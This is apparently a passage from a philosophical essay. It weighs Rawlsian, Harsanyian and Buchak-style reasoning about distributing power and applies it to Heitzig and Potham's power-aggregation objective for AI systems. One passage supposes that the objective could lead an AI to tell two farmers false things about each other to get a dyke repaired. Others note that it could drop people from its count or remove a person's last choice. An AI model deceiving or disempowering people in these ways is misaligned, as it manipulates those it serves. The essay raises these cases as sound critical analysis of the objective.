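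In Buchak's view, which she calls *relative prioritarianism*, a person's interests count for more because other people in the same society are better off. In Harsanyi's calculation with a curved utility, a bit matters more to people who have few bits, whatever anyone else has. A chooser can combine the two. Policy B came first with u = −2^(−I) alone, but policy C ranks above it if the chooser also uses r(p) = p².

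Buchak bases the case for caution on how people make decisions for one another. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should apply ice if you don't know his attitude to risk. Buchak's general rule is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless you know the person's attitude is different. The rule is less cautious than maximin, because it allows you to apply heat if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely, and Buchak thinks you should.

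This lets Buchak answer the objection about separate persons. People may take as many risks with their own lives as they reasonably wish, but anyone who trades one person's interests against another's must use the cautious weights that people owe to strangers. Buchak thinks this also explains the results of an experiment by Eric Nord. When his subjects judged how to distribute health, they counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

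Buchak agrees with Rawls that better-off people can accept a loss more easily, but only up to a point. They might accept losing 20 units of utility so that the worse-off gain 10, but they could hardly be expected to accept losing 2,000 for the same gain. Her view is more plausible than either extreme. Its weakness is that she does not say exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be. If p² is the limit, policy A wins (when every bit has the same value), but if p³ is still reasonable, policy C does.

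Weithman objects to the equal probabilities. To calculate their prospects, the choosers would have to know which social positions each principle would create and how many people would hold each. Under average utility, this depends partly on what wages would attract enough firefighters and teachers, which in turn depends on how different people value work, leisure and what their neighbours earn. Weithman doubts that the choosers could know all this, even with detailed information about their society's history and economy.

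Buchak argues that knowing the sizes of social classes would not bias the choosers, so the veil need not hide them. Weithman answers that the veil has purposes besides preventing bias. The principles for a society's basic structure should allow its citizens to criticise the features that produce its classes, such as unequal bargaining power in the labour market. If the choosers pick a principle because of those features, they have already taken them for granted.

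Harsanyi has a good reply to the first part of this objection. The choosers can adopt the principle of average utility without knowing how large the classes will be. Whatever their size, the principle selects the arrangement that is best for a person with an equal chance of being anyone, so those who later apply it can supply the figures. This reasoning relies on the *sure-thing principle*, according to which, if you would prefer an option however some unknown fact turned out, you should prefer it without knowing the fact. Buchak rejects this principle, so she cannot use the same reply, and her choosers may need more information than Harsanyi's.

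Weithman limits his objection to principles for the basic structure. He allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions that people can hardly answer without facts about a particular society, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. The choice among policies A, B and C is narrow in this sense, because the chooser already knows how many people would have each amount of power.

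## A guaranteed minimum or the highest possible minimum

Under either Rawls's rule or Harsanyi's, a chooser who dreads falling below a certain level of power has reason only to want everyone kept above that level. Showing that the minimum should be as high as possible requires a further argument, and the choosers' ignorance of their own positions may not provide one.

### What the fear of intolerable outcomes justifies

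Suppose that 3 bits of power is the least anyone could tolerate. Policies B and C both guarantee this, so the fear of an intolerable life is a reason to reject policy A but not to prefer C to B. Rawls's assumption that people care little about gains above the minimum doesn't favour C either. If power above 3 bits matters little, the first person gains little from having 4 bits instead of 3, and under policy C the other three each give up one bit to make that gain possible.

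The assumption would favour C only if people stopped caring about gains above 4 bits, the highest minimum that any of the three policies provides. That would be a coincidence, because the highest possible minimum depends on resources and technology, while the least that people can tolerate depends mostly on what people are like. A more capable AI system might raise the highest possible minimum to 10 bits without changing anyone's needs.

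The choosers may not know how much power is enough, and raising the minimum as a precaution has its own risks. If a tolerable life takes 4 bits, policy C is the only one that gives it to everybody, but if it takes 5, C gives it to nobody, while A and B each give it to three people out of four. Suppose a chooser has an equal chance of being any of the four people and thinks every whole number from 1 to 8 equally likely to be the threshold. She has a 78 percent chance of getting enough under policy A, 56 percent under B and 50 percent under C. These chances are proportional to the total number of bits, so a chooser this uncertain about the threshold would maximise the total.

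The philosopher R. M. Hare made a related point about insurance in 1973, in a passage quoted in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992). People insure their houses because losing one without the money to replace it would be a calamity. Hare argued that this strategy differs from maximin, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible. Suppose one policy costs $350 a year and leaves the owner to pay the first $1,000 of any damage, while another costs $1,200 and covers everything. Both prevent the calamity. In a year with a fire, the owner pays a total of $1,350 under the first policy and $1,200 under the second, so maximin requires the second. The owner then pays an extra $850 in every year without a fire to save $150 in a year with one.

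Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, defends Rawls's maximin argument against critics who find its satisfactory minimum imprecise. He holds that the minimum the choosers seek is not a level of primary goods, and that the difference principle does not supply it. This reading may strengthen the maximin argument, but it makes the argument less useful to someone who wants to maximise the smallest share. If the choosers can get a satisfactory minimum without the difference principle, their wish for one is no reason to adopt that principle.

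### Rawls's objections to a floor

In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls objected that maximising average utility subject to a floor leaves open how high the floor should be and how it should change with circumstances. People who set it by intuition might be following the difference principle without realising it. For example, a government might keep raising benefits until a further rise would slow the economy enough to make the poorest worse off. This is what the difference principle requires, even if ministers might call it maintaining a decent minimum.

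Vagueness is a problem for a floor in bits, because a floor of 1 bit selects policy A and a floor of 4 bits selects policy C. But the difference principle is also vague, because Rawls never gave the weights for its index. A society can also choose a level even when no exact level is clearly right. No fact about human development makes 18 the right voting age, but few people conclude from this that the voting age should be as low as possible.

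Rawls also doubted that people living on a bare minimum would remain loyal to a society in which others had much more. Whether they have reason to resent this depends on how the others came to have more, which is a question of reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, uses reciprocity to justify the difference principle to each person. He starts from Rawls's idea that fair cooperation benefits everyone compared with a benchmark of equality. Compared with the equal division under policy C, policy B gives the first person one bit less and the other three one bit more. She can reasonably ask why she should accept this, and telling her that she is above the floor doesn't answer her. Otsuka thinks Rawls and his utilitarian opponents both overlook that it matters morally whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could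 have been.

This is a better reason to go beyond a guaranteed minimum than the fear of intolerable outcomes, but it depends little on the veil of ignorance, because the first person has to know who she is to make her complaint. Behind the veil, she would know at most that policy B gave her a 25% chance of 3 bits and a 75% chance of 5.

### Student groups choosing a principle

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought philosophers could not work out by introspection what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they ran experiments. With colleagues, they put students from universities in Canada, the United States and Poland into small groups, usually of five. The students studied four principles and had to pass a test on them. The principles were the highest possible minimum income, the highest average income, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a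 limit on the gap between the richest and the poorest.

In most versions they then made practice choices for small sums, at $1 for every $10,000 of household income. A sample problem included these two distributions:

| Income class | One distribution | The distribution with the highest floor |
|---|---|---|
| High | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $21,000 | $19,000 |
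| Medium low | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $14,000 | $15,000 |

The highest floor gives the poorest class $1,000 more and costs the richest class $10,000.

Each group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and chose one. In most sessions the choice had to be unanimous. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select an income distribution and, except in versions where students earned their incomes by working, assigned each student a random place in it. The students did not know how many distributions there were or what incomes they contained. They therefore could not calculate their chances, much as Rawls required. The 81 groups that made a choice divided as follows:

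| Principle | Groups |
|---|---|
| Highest average above a floor | 63 |
| Highest average | 10 |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap | 7 |
| Highest floor | 1 |

Some versions of the experiment should have made the highest floor more attractive. In one, the practice problems had lower floors and higher top incomes. In another, each student started with a credit of $40, and the group chose how to distribute deductions from it. But only one group across all the versions chose the highest floor.

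Although a floor is an obvious compromise, the need for agreement doesn't seem to explain this result. In private rankings just before the discussion, the students gave the highest possible floor the lowest average score of the four principles. National background doesn't seem to explain the result either. Polish and North American students differed in their attitudes to risk and in their economic ambitions, but these differences did not predict what their groups chose.

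The students read that under the principle of the highest possible minimum, nobody's income can rise unless the income of the poorest rises too, which may have put some of them off. Leximin is less strict, because it allows gains to the better-off that leave the poorest no worse off. Rawls's own difference principle also applies only after equal liberties and fair opportunities are secured, and the students were not asked to consider these.

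One student in the transcripts supported a guaranteed minimum by saying, "I would like to see that everyone at least has the basic things." Many others worried that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work, or felt that people were entitled to what they earned. These worries apply less well to power, since guaranteeing a patient the right to refuse an operation does not make anyone work less. The wish to keep a chance of doing very well is more relevant to power, because people who don't know what they will want have reason to value a wide range of options.

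The groups also showed that people can agree on how high to set a floor. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, slightly above the $10,000 that the experimenters treated as a poverty level. In Poland it was about $19,700. Groups differed by several thousand dollars even within one university, so Rawls was right that the idea of a decent minimum does not determine a figure.

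### Lives and harvests

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, report seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People who first considered a problem without knowing their own place in it then made more utilitarian choices. The problems included a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or less effective charity. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from impartial thinking, not from probabilistic reasoning or a general habit of taking other people's perspectives.

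Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to a shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked participants which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were young or old. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise moved preferences towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to favouring the young.

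In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their findings to support consequentialism, the view that the outcomes of an act determine whether it is right. But the results do not count against giving priority to the worst-off. If either five people or one can be saved, someone dies in both cases, so maximin ranks the two options equally, while leximin, which also judges acts by their outcomes, favours saving the five. Maximin applied to length of life also favours the younger patient if a ventilator can save either a 25-year-old, who would then live to 80, or a 65-year-old, because the shorter of the two lives would last 65 years if the younger patient got it and only 25 if the older one did.

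Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 participants online and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four and was randomly assigned a field, which could be anything from sparse to dense. In four of the studies, participants believed that the other three players were people, but they were computer programs. The assistant could either help the players with the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with dense fields. Half the participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the other half chose afterwards.

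*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) reports that nearly three quarters of participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, compared with well under half of those who knew their position. The veil multiplied the odds of this choice by about 9 in the first study, though that estimate is very imprecise (2.7 to 37.6), and by 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest studies. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the outcomes, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Part of the effect may therefore come from wording that presents one option as help for the disadvantaged.

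In the first study, participants' general attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works partly by making people think about fairness, not only by making them fear a bad result. The difference is probably exaggerated, though, because people gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. Concern for other people can hardly be the whole explanation either, since the veil still made participants in the fourth study more likely to help those with sparse fields, even though they knew the other players were computer programs.

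The same experiments offer some support for Rawls's claim that people would find it easier to keep to the difference principle than to average utility. After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new position and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to that choice even though it would no longer benefit them. Only 29 percent of those who had chosen the larger harvest kept to theirs. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping to a principle, and even in the first round the largest bonus was £1.50.

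### Why the results differ

Frohlich and Oppenheimer found almost no support for the highest possible minimum, while most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants favoured the worst-off. The options each study offered explain much of this difference. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so a person who wanted a decent minimum and then a large harvest had to choose between helping the disadvantaged and guaranteeing them nothing. Their results therefore cannot show how many participants would have preferred a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future studies should include such a principle.

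The experiments also differed in what participants could know about their chances. A participant in the harvesting game had a one-in-four chance of each position. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did not know their chances when their groups chose. If unknown probabilities led people to the maximin rule, these students should have favored it most, yet they showed the least interest in it.

None of the experiments reproduced the choice that Rawls described, in which one option secures a satisfactory life and the others risk an intolerable one. Losing a few dollars or some imaginary trees is tolerable. In the dilemmas about lives, someone suffers an intolerable outcome whichever option is chosen, so no principle could guarantee a satisfactory minimum. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that people value a floor, but little evidence of how they would choose if their whole lives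 depended on it.

People's choices also depend on whether they are choosing for themselves or for others. The survey *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reports that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they have as a social planner. Many participants also reject the principle that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one improves a distribution, and they care a great deal about what causes income differences. Weidinger and colleagues, however, cite a 2010 experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when their choice affected others as well as themselves. This fits Buchak's view that people owe strangers more caution than they owe themselves.

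These experiments distributed income, harvests, donations or lives, not power. Weidinger and colleagues' assistant comes closest to the case of an AI system, but its principles determined how many trees people got, not what they could do. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel call their work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the United Kingdom. They add that choosing principles for AI requires democratic procedures as well as experiments.

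### What a floor on power could contain

The choosers fear particular things, such as being locked in or being operated on against their will, so a floor on power could be a list of abilities rather than a number of bits.

One of these is an *exit*, the ability to leave an arrangement. A resident can move out of a care home, an employee can resign, and a patient can stop using an AI system that manages her appointments and ask for a human instead. The exit has to be usable in practice. A resident who may leave at any time but has no money and nowhere to go is little better off than one who is locked in, so guaranteeing her an exit may mean paying for transport and finding her another room.

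A *veto over one's own affairs* allows a person to refuse an operation, a move to another ward or the release of her medical records. Everyone can have this veto at once, because one patient's refusal of surgery takes nothing away from another. Vetoes over shared matters can cause deadlock. If two flatmates could each veto any change to the thermostat, they might be stuck with a temperature neither likes. Some decisions are hard to classify as personal or shared, such as refusing a vaccine against a contagious disease.

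A vote is a more suitable minimum for shared matters. One vote gives a person little power, but neglected people can combine their votes. If nine patients on a ward decide the visiting hours by majority, any five who vote together get their way.

An AI system that maximised the lowest power score would not reliably protect these abilities. Suppose a care-home resident can go out in the afternoon or stay in, and can choose any of four lunches, which gives her 8 combinations, or 3 bits. If the system locks the door and has the kitchen offer 16 lunches, she has 4 bits. If she is the least powerful person the system serves, the maximin objective favours locking the door. A floor of 3 bits would also allow this, and so might an objective that strongly protects a person's last bit of power, because the lunches leave her with several. A right to go out would forbid locking the door, however many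 lunches the kitchen offered.

A designer could make the door count for more by listing every place the resident might visit as a separate goal. If the resident could visit any of seven places or stay in, and choose from four lunches, she would have 32 combinations, and the kitchen would need more than 32 dishes to make up for a locked door. A long enough menu could therefore still make up for it, and the designer would have to think of the places in advance.

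The same reasoning supports rights that people cannot permanently sell. Those with the least power are the most likely to accept bad terms. If the law lets a hostel demand a promise never to leave in exchange for a bed, a homeless man may have no better option than to promise. If the law forbids such promises, the hostel might still offer him the bed, though it might also offer fewer beds. A chooser behind the veil has to consider that she might be in his position.

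Such a restriction has drawbacks even when nobody exploits anyone. A man with an addiction may want a clinic to keep him for a month even if he later begs to leave, and an absolute right to leave would prevent this. The law could let him suspend the right for a fixed period, with an independent doctor checking on him, but not let him give it up permanently.

Some people cannot use these rights themselves. An unconscious patient needs someone to refuse treatment for her, and a person with severe dementia may need help to decide whether to move. No one can fully guarantee an ability either, since lifts break down and fires block exits. A workable rule would forbid staff and AI systems from taking away the listed abilities, and set a deadline for restoring them after an accident. If the only lift in a building fails, for example, the managers might have one day to repair it or provide another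 way out for residents who use wheelchairs.

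## What an AI objective that favours the least-empowered person does

Heitzig and Potham propose an alternative to both a floor and the maximin objective. In their objective, every gain in a person's power counts, but it counts for less the more power that person already has. How closely the objective resembles Rawls's difference principle depends mostly on its inequality-aversion parameter, ξ.

### From individual power to a single score

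The AI system first estimates each person's power I, in bits, from the goals they could attain. It then combines these estimates into one score for the group,

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all the people. One can read a person's term, 2^(−ξI), as a measure of how disempowered they are. It is 1 for someone with 0 bits and shrinks towards zero as their power grows. The smaller the sum, the higher the score.

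With ξ = 1, a person who can attain k outcomes adds 1/k to the sum. The three policies for four people then compare as follows:

| | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A (1, 8, 8, 8) | 1/2 + 3/256 ≈ 0.512 | 0.97 |
| Policy B (3, 5, 5, 5) | 1/8 + 3/32 ≈ 0.219 | 2.19 |
| Policy C (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4/16 = 0.25 | 2.00 |

Policy B ranks first. Under policy A, the first person accounts for about 98 percent of the sum. Giving the other three people unlimited power would raise the score only from 0.97 to 1, so a system can't improve much on policy A without helping the first person.

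According to Heitzig and Potham, when people have many options, ξ = 1 lets the system make up for taking one option from a person by giving two to someone with equally many, or five to someone with twice as many. For example, if a person with 20 options loses one, the sum rises by 0.0026. Giving two more options to another person with 20 lowers it by 0.0045, and giving five more to a person with 40 lowers it by 0.0028.

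For a fixed group of people, P ranks outcomes in the same order as a chooser with the utility function u = −2^(−ξI) who had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. This is because dividing the sum by the number of people turns it into an average without changing the order. The objective is therefore formally closer to Harsanyi's view than to Rawls's, although the 2026 paper cites neither of them and its argument does not use a veil of ignorance. The designer has to pick ξ, which Harsanyi's chooser would get from her own attitude to risk.

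### Why the axioms exclude maximin and leximin

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions, or axioms, that they think a measure of a group's power should meet. The maximin objective and leximin each fail at least one of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping two people's amounts of power changes nothing | meets | meets |
| Strict monotonicity | The score rises if one person gains and nobody loses | fails | meets |
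| Continuity | Tiny changes in power never make the score jump | meets | fails |
| Independence | A person with the same power under two options does not affect their order | fails | meets |
| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | meets | meets |
| Delay invariance | Delaying everyone's goals equally does not change the order of options | meets | meets |
| Inequality aversion | Moving bits from a more to a less powerful person raises the score, if it does not reverse their order | fails | meets |
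| Limited trade-off | Of two equally powerful people, one can suffer a loss that no gain to the other makes up for | meets | meets |

The maximin objective fails strict monotonicity because it ranks (4, 4, 4, 5) level with (4, 4, 4, 4). It also fails independence. For example, the unconscious patient has 0 bits whatever the system does, so the objective ranks giving another patient 3 bits level with giving her 8. If the first patient woke up and had 9 bits under both options, the objective would rank giving her 8 bits higher, even though the choice still made no difference to his power. P ranks 8 bits higher in both cases.

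Leximin fails only continuity. Suppose one option gives two people 4 and 5 bits, and another gives the first person slightly less than 4 bits and the second person 9. Leximin ranks the first option higher however small the shortfall is, but ranks the second higher if the shortfall is zero, which no continuous score can do.

The formula follows from the conditions. Anonymity, strict monotonicity, continuity and independence imply that the system must rank outcomes by a sum Σ f(I), where f is the same increasing function for everyone. An equal delay subtracts the same number of bits from each person, so delay invariance leaves only three possible shapes for f: a straight line, which ranks outcomes by total power; a curve that gets steeper as power grows; or −2^(−ξI), which levels off. Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to select the last. One further condition,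 about a single person with two unrelated sets of choices, fixes the logarithm in P and does not affect the ranking.

The disempowerment focus alone would be enough to select the last shape, because with either of the others, one person's unlimited power would outweigh everyone else's contribution. A designer who accepts this modest-looking condition along with the earlier ones is therefore committed to inequality aversion.

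Continuity is useful in practice because the system estimates people's power with its own model, which will contain errors. If it underestimates the worst-off person's power by a thousandth of a bit, a system using leximin may give up large gains to everyone else, while P barely changes.

But continuity also has a moral implication, that some small loss to the worst-off person is worth accepting for a large gain to someone else. A follower of Rawls has little reason to grant this in general. Rawls's own strict priority of basic liberties over income also violates continuity. The axioms therefore show what a designer must give up to use maximin or leximin, but they do not refute either rule.

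### How well ξ protects a person's last choice

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 to discourage the system from "taking away a person's last binary choice". A corollary in the 2026 version shows how far this protection goes.

Suppose that k + 1 people have 1 bit each, so their terms add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). One of them then falls to 0 bits, and that person's term alone becomes 1. However much power the other k people gain, their terms stay above zero, so the new sum is always greater than 1. The change must therefore lower P if the original sum was at most 1, which means

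k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, the objective protects a person against gains to one other person. With ξ = 2, it protects against gains to three others, and with ξ = 10, against gains to 1,023.

At ξ = 1, the protection can fail when just two other people benefit from one person's loss. If three people can each choose between two outcomes, the sum is 1.5. If the system takes away the first person's choice and lets each of the others choose among five outcomes, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. To rule out such trades however many of the world's eight billion people benefit, ξ would have to be about 33.

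That figure assumes that everyone else also has only 1 bit. People who start with more have less to gain on this scale. If each of the others has b bits, the condition becomes

k ≤ (2^ξ − 1) × 2^(ξ(b − 1)).

If eight billion people each have 20 bits of power, or about a million attainable outcomes, ξ ≈ 1.7 is enough to stop gains to them from outweighing the loss of another person's last bit. A designer who expects most people to have plenty of power can therefore use a much lower value. But the number of bits, and so the protection, depends on which goals the designer lists.

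A very high ξ has its own drawback. With ξ = 33, raising one person from 1 bit to 1.12 bits outweighs raising eight billion others from 2 bits to any level. That person can then attain slightly more than two outcomes, while everyone else misses out on an unlimited number. Harsanyi objected to maximin because it produces this kind of result.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to *minimal individual rights*, an idea from welfare economics. But their formula protects such rights only loosely. A patient's right to refuse an operation does not normally get weaker as more people stand to benefit from overriding it. Under the formula, at any finite ξ, enough beneficiaries can outweigh the loss of her last bit of power if they start at the same level of power as she does.

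The corollary also applies only when someone loses their last bit completely. Suppose two patients can each accept or refuse an operation, so each has 1 bit. The system could have staff follow the first patient's decision only three times in four, and use the time saved to offer the second patient 16 treatments. If ζ, the exponent that expresses a preference for reliability, is 2, the first patient still has 0.17 bits. At ξ = 1 the sum falls from 1 to about 0.95, so the system would favour the change, even though the first patient hardly has a right to refuse if staff override a refusal a quarter of the time.

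Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the score as a constraint. The system would help its user with whatever the user wanted, as long as this did not reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This sets a minimum only for the group, so one person could still lose a great deal of power if others gained enough. Protecting each person would require a separate constraint for each, and sometimes no available action would satisfy them all. Heitzig and Potham note that even a single constraint on the aggregate may be impossible to meet.

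### Who is in the sum, and when

P depends on how many people the system counts. Under policy C the four people have 4 bits each and P is 2. If a fifth person with 4 bits joins them, P falls to 1.68, although nobody has lost anything. If the first person under policy A is left out of the sum, P rises from 0.97 to 6.42. A system that could decide whom to count would get the highest P by leaving out the people the objective is meant to protect.

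Heitzig and Potham use a fixed set of people, so in their model someone who dies would stay in the sum with little or no power. They expect problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human when a system affects very many people. Using an average instead of a sum would only partly help. Adding a fifth person with 4 bits under policy C would then not change the score, but removing the least powerful person under policy A would still raise it.

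The system also has to compare different times and uncertain futures. It calculates P for each future moment and combines the results into a long-term score,

L = −log2 E[(Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP))^ρ].

Here E is the average over possible futures, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. A positive η makes the system favour steady power over large swings. For example, with η = 1 and no discounting, a score of 2 on each of two days is better than 0 on one day and 4 on the other. A larger ρ makes the system penalise uncertainty more.

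The formula aggregates across people at each moment and then across time, so it penalises taking turns. Suppose two neighbours share an adapted car. If they use it on alternate days, the one with the car has 5 bits and the other has 1. If they make every trip together, each has 2 bits a day. At ξ = 1, P is 0.91 each day if they take turns and 1.00 if they travel together. The system therefore favours joint trips whatever the value of η, even though taking turns would give each neighbour an average of 3 bits.

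Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over time and then compares people. With η = 0.1, it would favour taking turns. The order of these steps can change who counts as least powerful, independently of ξ. The alternative is closer to Rawls, who compared people's prospects over their whole lives. They chose the opposite order mainly for practical reasons, including that the system can then treat a version of P as its reward at each moment.

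### From the score to an action

The system chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term score it expects from that action and β sets how strongly it favours higher scores. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the system gets closer to always taking the action with the highest expected score. Heitzig and Potham call this *soft maximization*.

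Suppose the system faces a single choice among policies A, B and C, with ξ = η = ρ = 1 and no later effects, so that Q equals P. With β = 5, it chooses B with about 65 percent probability, C with 34 percent and A with 1 percent. If it faced a hundred such choices, it would have about a 61 percent chance of choosing A at least once. A small chance matters more when a choice is irreversible, because the first person might be left with 1 bit permanently.

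Heitzig (2025), in *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, described an agent that fully maximised the score as "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its own model of the world and his definition of power. But he proposed soft maximisation, because the model may be wrong and the score leaves out some aspects of power. This precaution is reasonable, since fully maximising a flawed measure may do a lot of damage. However, the guarantee concerns humanity as a whole. At ξ = 1, even full maximisation would take away one person's last choice to give two others five options each.

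When the system can divide resources between two people, Heitzig and Potham expect it to divide them equally unless power rises very steeply with resources. Equipment that is useless unless complete can cause such a rise. Suppose $10,000 would buy one powered wheelchair, which would give its user 6 bits of power and leave the other person with 0, while $5,000 each would buy aids that give both people 0.5 bits. At ξ = 1 the system would buy the wheelchair, and giving it to either person would score equally well. At ξ = 3 it would split the money, as the maximin objective would.

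Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality. More troublingly, it might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two farmers would each repair a shared dyke only if they expected the other to help. The system could get the dyke repaired, and increase both farmers' power, by telling each that the other had already started. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for differences between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and its own predictions. Without such a penalty, the objective is hard to reconcile with Rawls's requirement that people be able to understand and accept the principles they live under.

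### What the experiments tested

Heitzig and Potham support most of these predictions with small mathematical models and informal reasoning. The 2026 version contains no experiments, and the 2025 version contains one, with a robot and a simulated human in a gridworld. The human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but could not open the door. The robot did not know the human's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal.

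In training, the robot first learned how the human would act for each possible goal, assuming the human expected the robot to be as unhelpful as its commitments allowed. It then learned its own behaviour from the power score, with ξ = 1 and β = 5. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This suggests that a system can learn to help someone without knowing what they want, at least in a very simple setting. It provides no evidence about how the system would treat several people, because the robot never had to choose whom to help. With one human, the sum has a single term and P is ξ times that person's power, so any positive ξ favours the same outcomes at a given moment.

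The closest evidence involving more than one person comes from Yang and colleagues, whose assistant maximised the sum of a user's and a bystander's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's formula also amounts to adding up two people's scores, up to a rescaling, as ξ approaches zero. The experiment therefore tested an objective with no aversion to inequality, and it used a different measure of control.

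Yang and colleagues ran this test on 110 layouts, separate from the 400 used for their main results. The simulated people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced it. The user reached fewer goals, but the bystander reached more. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, both still did better than with an assistant that acted at random, so the user lost only some of the extra help.

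Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and saw no obvious way to choose other weights. Heitzig and Potham's formula would provide such weights. If the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1, a small gain for the bystander counts four times as much as the same gain for the user at ξ = 1, and sixteen times as much at ξ = 2. The weights become more equal as the gap between the two people closes.

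Unequal weights might help most when the assistant harms the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout from the main experiment, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and an assistant that served only the user left it there because the user never needed that corner. An assistant that gave priority to the less powerful person would have a strong reason to move the box. In other layouts, the assistant built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it, or stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. No one has tested whether a higher ξ would prevent such harm, or how much worse off it would leave the user.

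Both approaches also require a lot of information. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant may not have information about every bystander's available actions, especially when there are many bystanders. Heitzig and Potham's system would need this information too, along with information about how each person would pursue each possible goal.

Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measures in larger environments and testing the approach, but it does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026. There also seems to be no published experiment that compares their formula with a maximin or leximin version. Other researchers have made progress on scale. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current situation, and trains the agent to reach situations where that number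 is high. In the survival game Crafter, this led to behaviour such as building a house. The method increases the AI agent's own empowerment, so it may help with measurement but does not address how to divide power among people.

A small but useful first test could involve a robot with one key and two people behind locked doors. Like the AI tutor, the robot would choose between a tiny gain for the less powerful person and a large gain for the other. With the tutor's figures, the maximin objective and Heitzig and Potham's formula at ξ = 1 favour different doors. Researchers could then add errors to the robot's estimates of each person's power and see how often each objective leads it to open the wrong door.

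## Whether an argument about institutions applies to an AI system's objective

Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society and leave most decisions within it to other standards. A baker who sells her last loaf to the first customer in the queue does nothing unjust, even if a poorer customer is behind him. Rawls relies on taxes, benefits and property law to treat both customers fairly. An AI system that always tries to raise the lowest level of power is like a baker who compares her customers' whole lives before each sale. So even if people in the original position would choose institutions that maximize the lowest level of power, it doesn't follow that an AI system should pursue this aim in every decision.

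### Doctors, universities and whole societies

In a 1974 reply to Harsanyi, Rawls wrote that the maximin criterion did not cover small-scale questions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, and called it "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered in a postscript to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that his examples work just as well on a large scale. A national health service has to decide whether its scarce doctors should treat the patients who would benefit most or the ones who are most hopelessly ill, and in a major country this affects several hundred thousand people. Harsanyi also argued that if one principle governs situations with more than x people and another governs smaller ones, someone has to say what x is and why morality changes there.

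A better answer than a boundary number is that the difference principle compares the lifetime prospects of representative people under different sets of rules, whereas a doctor compares patients who are already ill. The two comparisons can favour opposite treatments. Suppose the poorest residents of a town depend on a hospital that can treat ten patients a year. Each year ten arrive with a terminal illness and would gain two months from treatment, and another ten arrive with a curable infection and would gain 20 years. Always treating whoever is worst off on arrival adds 20 months of life a year in total, while treating whoever would gain most adds 200 years. A poor resident who doesn't yet know which illness she will get has far better prospects under the second rule, so the difference principle supports it, even though the worst-off patients always go untreated.

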